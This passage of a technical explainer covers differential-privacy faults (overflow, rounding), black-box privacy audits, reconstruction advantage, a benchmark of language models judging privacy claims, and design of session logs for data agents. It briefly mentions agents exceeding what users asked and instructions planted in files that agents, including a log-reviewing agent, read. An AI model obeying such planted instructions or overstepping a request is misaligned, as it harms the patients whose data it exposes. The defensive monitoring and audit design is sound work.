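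One cause is overflow. Suppose a hospital caps each patient's cost at £10,000 and stores totals in pence as 32-bit whole numbers. The largest total it can store is about £21.475 million, and on many systems anything larger wraps round to a negative number. A group of patients costs £21.472 million, and the agent adds one more patient, who cost £5,000. The stored total becomes about −£21.473 million, a change of nearly £43 million. The noise at ε = 0.5 has a scale of only £20,000, so it doesn't hide the minus sign, which shows that the patient is in the group.

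Rounding causes a similar fault. A common 32-bit format for decimals cannot store every whole number above 16,777,216, so adding 1 to a total of 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. A sum of patients' costs would therefore include a thousand £1 costs added at the start, but omit them all if they were added after the total reached that figure. Databases often do not guarantee the order in which they read rows, so changing one record could in principle change the order and move the total by £1,000.

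The paper's repairs change or restrict how the software adds, so that one person's effect on the total returns to, or close to, the expected limit. For whole numbers, the hospital can use a wider format and check that the number of patients times the cap cannot overflow it. For decimals, it can calculate the worst possible rounding error and include it in the sensitivity. Curators should test the version they run, using a table whose total lies just below the largest number the format can hold, because a library's fix may cover one kind of sum and not another.

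### An empirical privacy audit, step by step

An audit can find many of these faults without reading the code. It treats the interface as a closed box and tries to tell two datasets apart. To audit the hospital's counts, an auditor would do the following:

1. Make two datasets that are identical except for one person, so that the true counts are 40 and 39. They can be artificial, because the guarantee has to hold for every such pair.
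2. Run the same query many times on each dataset, with fresh noise each time.
3. Choose a rule for guessing which dataset produced an answer, such as "guess 40 if the answer is 40 or more". The auditor should choose it on separate trial runs, because a rule picked to fit the final runs would look too good.
4. Measure how often the rule guesses 40 when the count is 40 (the true positive rate) and when it is 39 (the false positive rate).
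5. Calculate the smallest epsilon that allows those two rates.

The last step comes straight from the definition of differential privacy. The answers that lead the auditor to guess 40 form a set of outputs, so the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Turning this round gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose the interface claims ε = 0.5, but a programmer has mistakenly halved the noise, so the real ε is 1. The rule returns 40 half the time when the count is 40 and about 18.4% of the time when it is 39. With δ = 0, the formula gives ln(0.5 / 0.184), or about 1. With the correct noise, the rule would return 40 about 30.3% of the time when the count is 39, and the formula would give about 0.5.

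The measured rates vary by chance, so a careful auditor uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. The table shows the bound this gives at 95% confidence for typical results.

| Runs on each dataset | Guessed 40 when it was 40 | Guessed 40 when it was 39 | Epsilon is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 184 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,839 | 0.9 |

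With 100 runs, the faulty interface passes, since a bound of 0.4 is compatible with the claim of 0.5. With 1,000 it fails. This is cheap for a count, which takes a fraction of a second, but expensive when each run means training a large model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPrivBench*, note that several recent methods reduce the number of runs for this reason. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked six data agents.)

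### Why a pass is not a proof

An audit gives a lower bound on epsilon, so it can disprove a claim but never prove one. The auditor tries particular datasets, queries and guessing rules, and these may not expose the worst leak. The rule in the example checks only whether the answer is at least 40. It would miss Mironov's leak, which is in the sixteenth digit, and any leak through running time, which it doesn't measure. The audit would reveal an overflow only if one of the test totals were near the limit.

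An audit may also underestimate the real privacy loss because its attacker is weak. QuerySnout, for example, guessed a secret correctly about 64% of the time against the Laplace interface with ε = 1. If its errors were equally likely for either value of the secret, that accuracy implies an epsilon of at least ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.6.

Large claimed values of epsilon are hard to refute. Suppose an interface adds no noise, and an auditor runs it 10,000 times on each dataset and always guesses correctly. The false positive rate could still be as high as 0.04%, so the auditor can conclude only that epsilon is at least about 7.9. This audit therefore could not refute a claim of ε = 20, even though the interface returns exact answers. Snowflake's default of 233 is far beyond what any such test could contradict. Audits are most useful for curators who claim a small epsilon.

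### Measuring what participation adds

The two-dataset test checks only whether one person's data changed the answer, but curators usually want to know how well an attacker could recover a diagnosis or a whole record. An older measure, reconstruction robustness, limits the chance that an attacker reconstructs a record to within some margin of error. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can mislead in two ways.

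The measure counts correct guesses that don't depend on the person's data. If 80% of a clinic's patients have a condition, an attacker who always guesses "yes" is right 80% of the time without sending a query. The risk would be high by this measure, and a curator who used it to set the noise would add more than necessary.

The older theory also assumes that the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues gave attackers specific facts and found that their success exceeded the theory's limits, including on models trained with a standard differentially private method. The assumption looks even less safe when an agent can compile a profile from the web in minutes.

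Their alternative, reconstruction advantage, subtracts what the attacker could have guessed anyway. It builds on an existing measure for a single secret attribute:

advantage = Pr[correct guess when the target's record is in the data] − Pr[correct guess when someone else's record is in its place]

In the clinic, always guessing "yes" has an advantage of zero. If the answers raise the attacker's accuracy from 80% to 85% when the target is included, but leave it at 80% when someone else takes the target's place, the advantage is 5 percentage points. Reconstruction advantage extends this measure to whole records and to partial matches, such as when an attacker recovers the number plate in a photograph but gets the background wrong.

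Differential privacy limits an attacker's advantage whatever the attacker knows. With δ = 0, no event's probability can differ between two neighbouring datasets by more than (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1). This caps the advantage at 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1, 24 for ε = 0.5 and 46 for ε = 1. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also prove a tighter limit that depends on the attacker's knowledge, and construct the best possible attack for any given system. Calculating the tighter limit requires full knowledge of how the system works, so an outside auditor of closed software has to use looser ones. A curator who cannot predict what an agent will find on the web should also prefer the worst-case limit.

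Guerra-Balboa and colleagues turned the measure into an audit and tested it on local differential privacy, where people add noise to their own data before handing it over. The audit estimated the real epsilon more closely than an earlier tool, LDP Auditor, for every method they tested. They have not applied it to a curator's query interface, although the theory covers one.

### Whether language models can judge a privacy claim

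Auditors test finished software, but a curator would prefer to catch mistakes at the design stage. *DPrivBench*, published in April 2026, tests whether language models can do this. Each of its 713 questions describes a procedure and a claimed guarantee, and the model has to decide whether the claim holds.

Textbook procedures make up 588 of the questions. For each combination of 49 functions and six standard ways of adding noise, the researchers wrote a correct version and one with too little noise. The two versions differ in a single term, so a model cannot succeed by recognising the name of a method. One function sums the distances of n values between 0 and 1 from their average. Its sensitivity is 2(n − 1)/n, which is 1.95 for 40 people. A model that assumed a sensitivity of 1 would approve noise of about half the necessary size.

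The other 125 questions come from research papers. The claim is false in 83 of these questions, so a model that always answered "no" would score 66%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in their stronger reasoning modes, were highly accurate on the textbook questions, but every other model made a noticeable number of errors. Results were worst on the research questions, where no model did consistently well, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving the models relevant reference material helped noticeably. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

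A model could therefore serve as a second reader for a simple count or sum, where a missed error is usually a wrong sensitivity. Its approval is less reliable for an unusual design, where a curator most needs help. The questions also describe procedures in mathematical notation, so a correct "yes" does not rule out problems with rounding, overflow or running time. Wang and colleagues recommend deploying human-verified libraries and using models to help at the design stage.

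### What a session log has to hold

A sound interface limits what answers can reveal, but curators also need to know who is collecting those answers, especially where the interface has no formal guarantee or the budget is generous. Lahjouji and Colaco identify leaks through combined answers and inference across sessions as the two least-protected risks for data agents. Of the controls they reviewed, only information-flow control covered both. Logs that record each session separately do not help against either risk.

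| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The person behind each request, as well as the account, agent and session | Queries spread over several sessions or hidden behind a shared account |
| The user's request and the query that the database actually ran | Reworded repeats, and an agent that does more than the user asked |
| The noisy answer, its epsilon and the running total | Overspending, and reports that do not match the answers |
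| Refusals, errors and reply times | Someone testing the minimum group size or timing the replies |
| Files and text that the agent read | Planted instructions and false evidence |
| The destination of each result | Data leaving by email, web address or shared table |

The log has to go back far enough to catch an attacker who spreads queries over months. Gadotti and colleagues' cloning attack on Diffix needed a median of 304 queries per person. At one query a day that takes ten months, and if the curator deleted each entry after 90 days, the log would never hold more than 90 of those queries. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts. Cohen and Nissim sent 3,500 queries, which would be 175 each for 20 accounts, or less than one per working day over a year.

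The simplest search is for pairs of queries whose groups differ by only one or two people, whoever sent them. Among 3,500 queries there are about six million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. This finds differencing attacks but not Cohen and Nissim's, because two random subsets of 73 loans typically differ by about 36. To check for that attack, the reviewer could run it on the logged answers and see how many records it recovers. The task is easier with a differentially private interface, because the running total of epsilon already limits what any combination of answers can reveal, and the curator needs the log mainly to confirm that the total is right.

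Honest work can look suspicious. For example, an analyst who repeats a query each morning will produce pairs that differ by one newly admitted patient. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and the search flags 90% of attacks and 5% of honest sessions. It would flag 9 attacks and about 500 honest sessions, so fewer than one alert in 50 would be real. Someone has to decide how many alerts the reviewers can handle.

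A review also happens after the answers have been released. It can stop the next query, but blocking an account because a query matched exactly one patient would leak information, just as refusing a query based on the true count would.

### Who may read the log

The log is sensitive partly because of the queries in it. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a query encodes the agent's intent. A query about a 43-year-old surgeon with HIV reveals that someone suspects the surgeon has HIV, whether or not that is true.

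A session log can also contain exact data that the interface was built to hide. Databases often record how many rows a query matched. If the log shows 40 beside the noisy answer of 42.7, anyone who reads it learns the exact count, without the noise and without using any of the privacy budget. In the raw-table design, a full record of the agent's working text would include the 40 patients' rows, which would stay in the log after the hospital had deleted them from the database.

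Analysts should see only their own requests and noisy answers. If they could read one another's, they could pool answers across personal budgets without colluding. The security staff who review the log should not be the people whose queries are in it, and the curator should record their access too. The agent's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, since an attacker who controlled the agent would have a reason to tamper with the log.

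The curator could limit the risk by splitting the log. It could keep the queries, noisy answers and epsilon totals for as long as the patients' records stay in the data, because an attacker can still combine old answers with new ones. It could store row counts, error details and working text separately, give fewer people access to them, and delete them after a few weeks. This follows Near and Darais's advice to collect no more than necessary, but if reviewers discover an attack in month ten, its clearest traces may have been deleted months earlier.

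Curators with millions of log entries may want an agent to read them. That agent would read text from every user and from every file that other agents had opened, including any planted instructions. It should have no way to send data out or to change the log or anyone's permissions.
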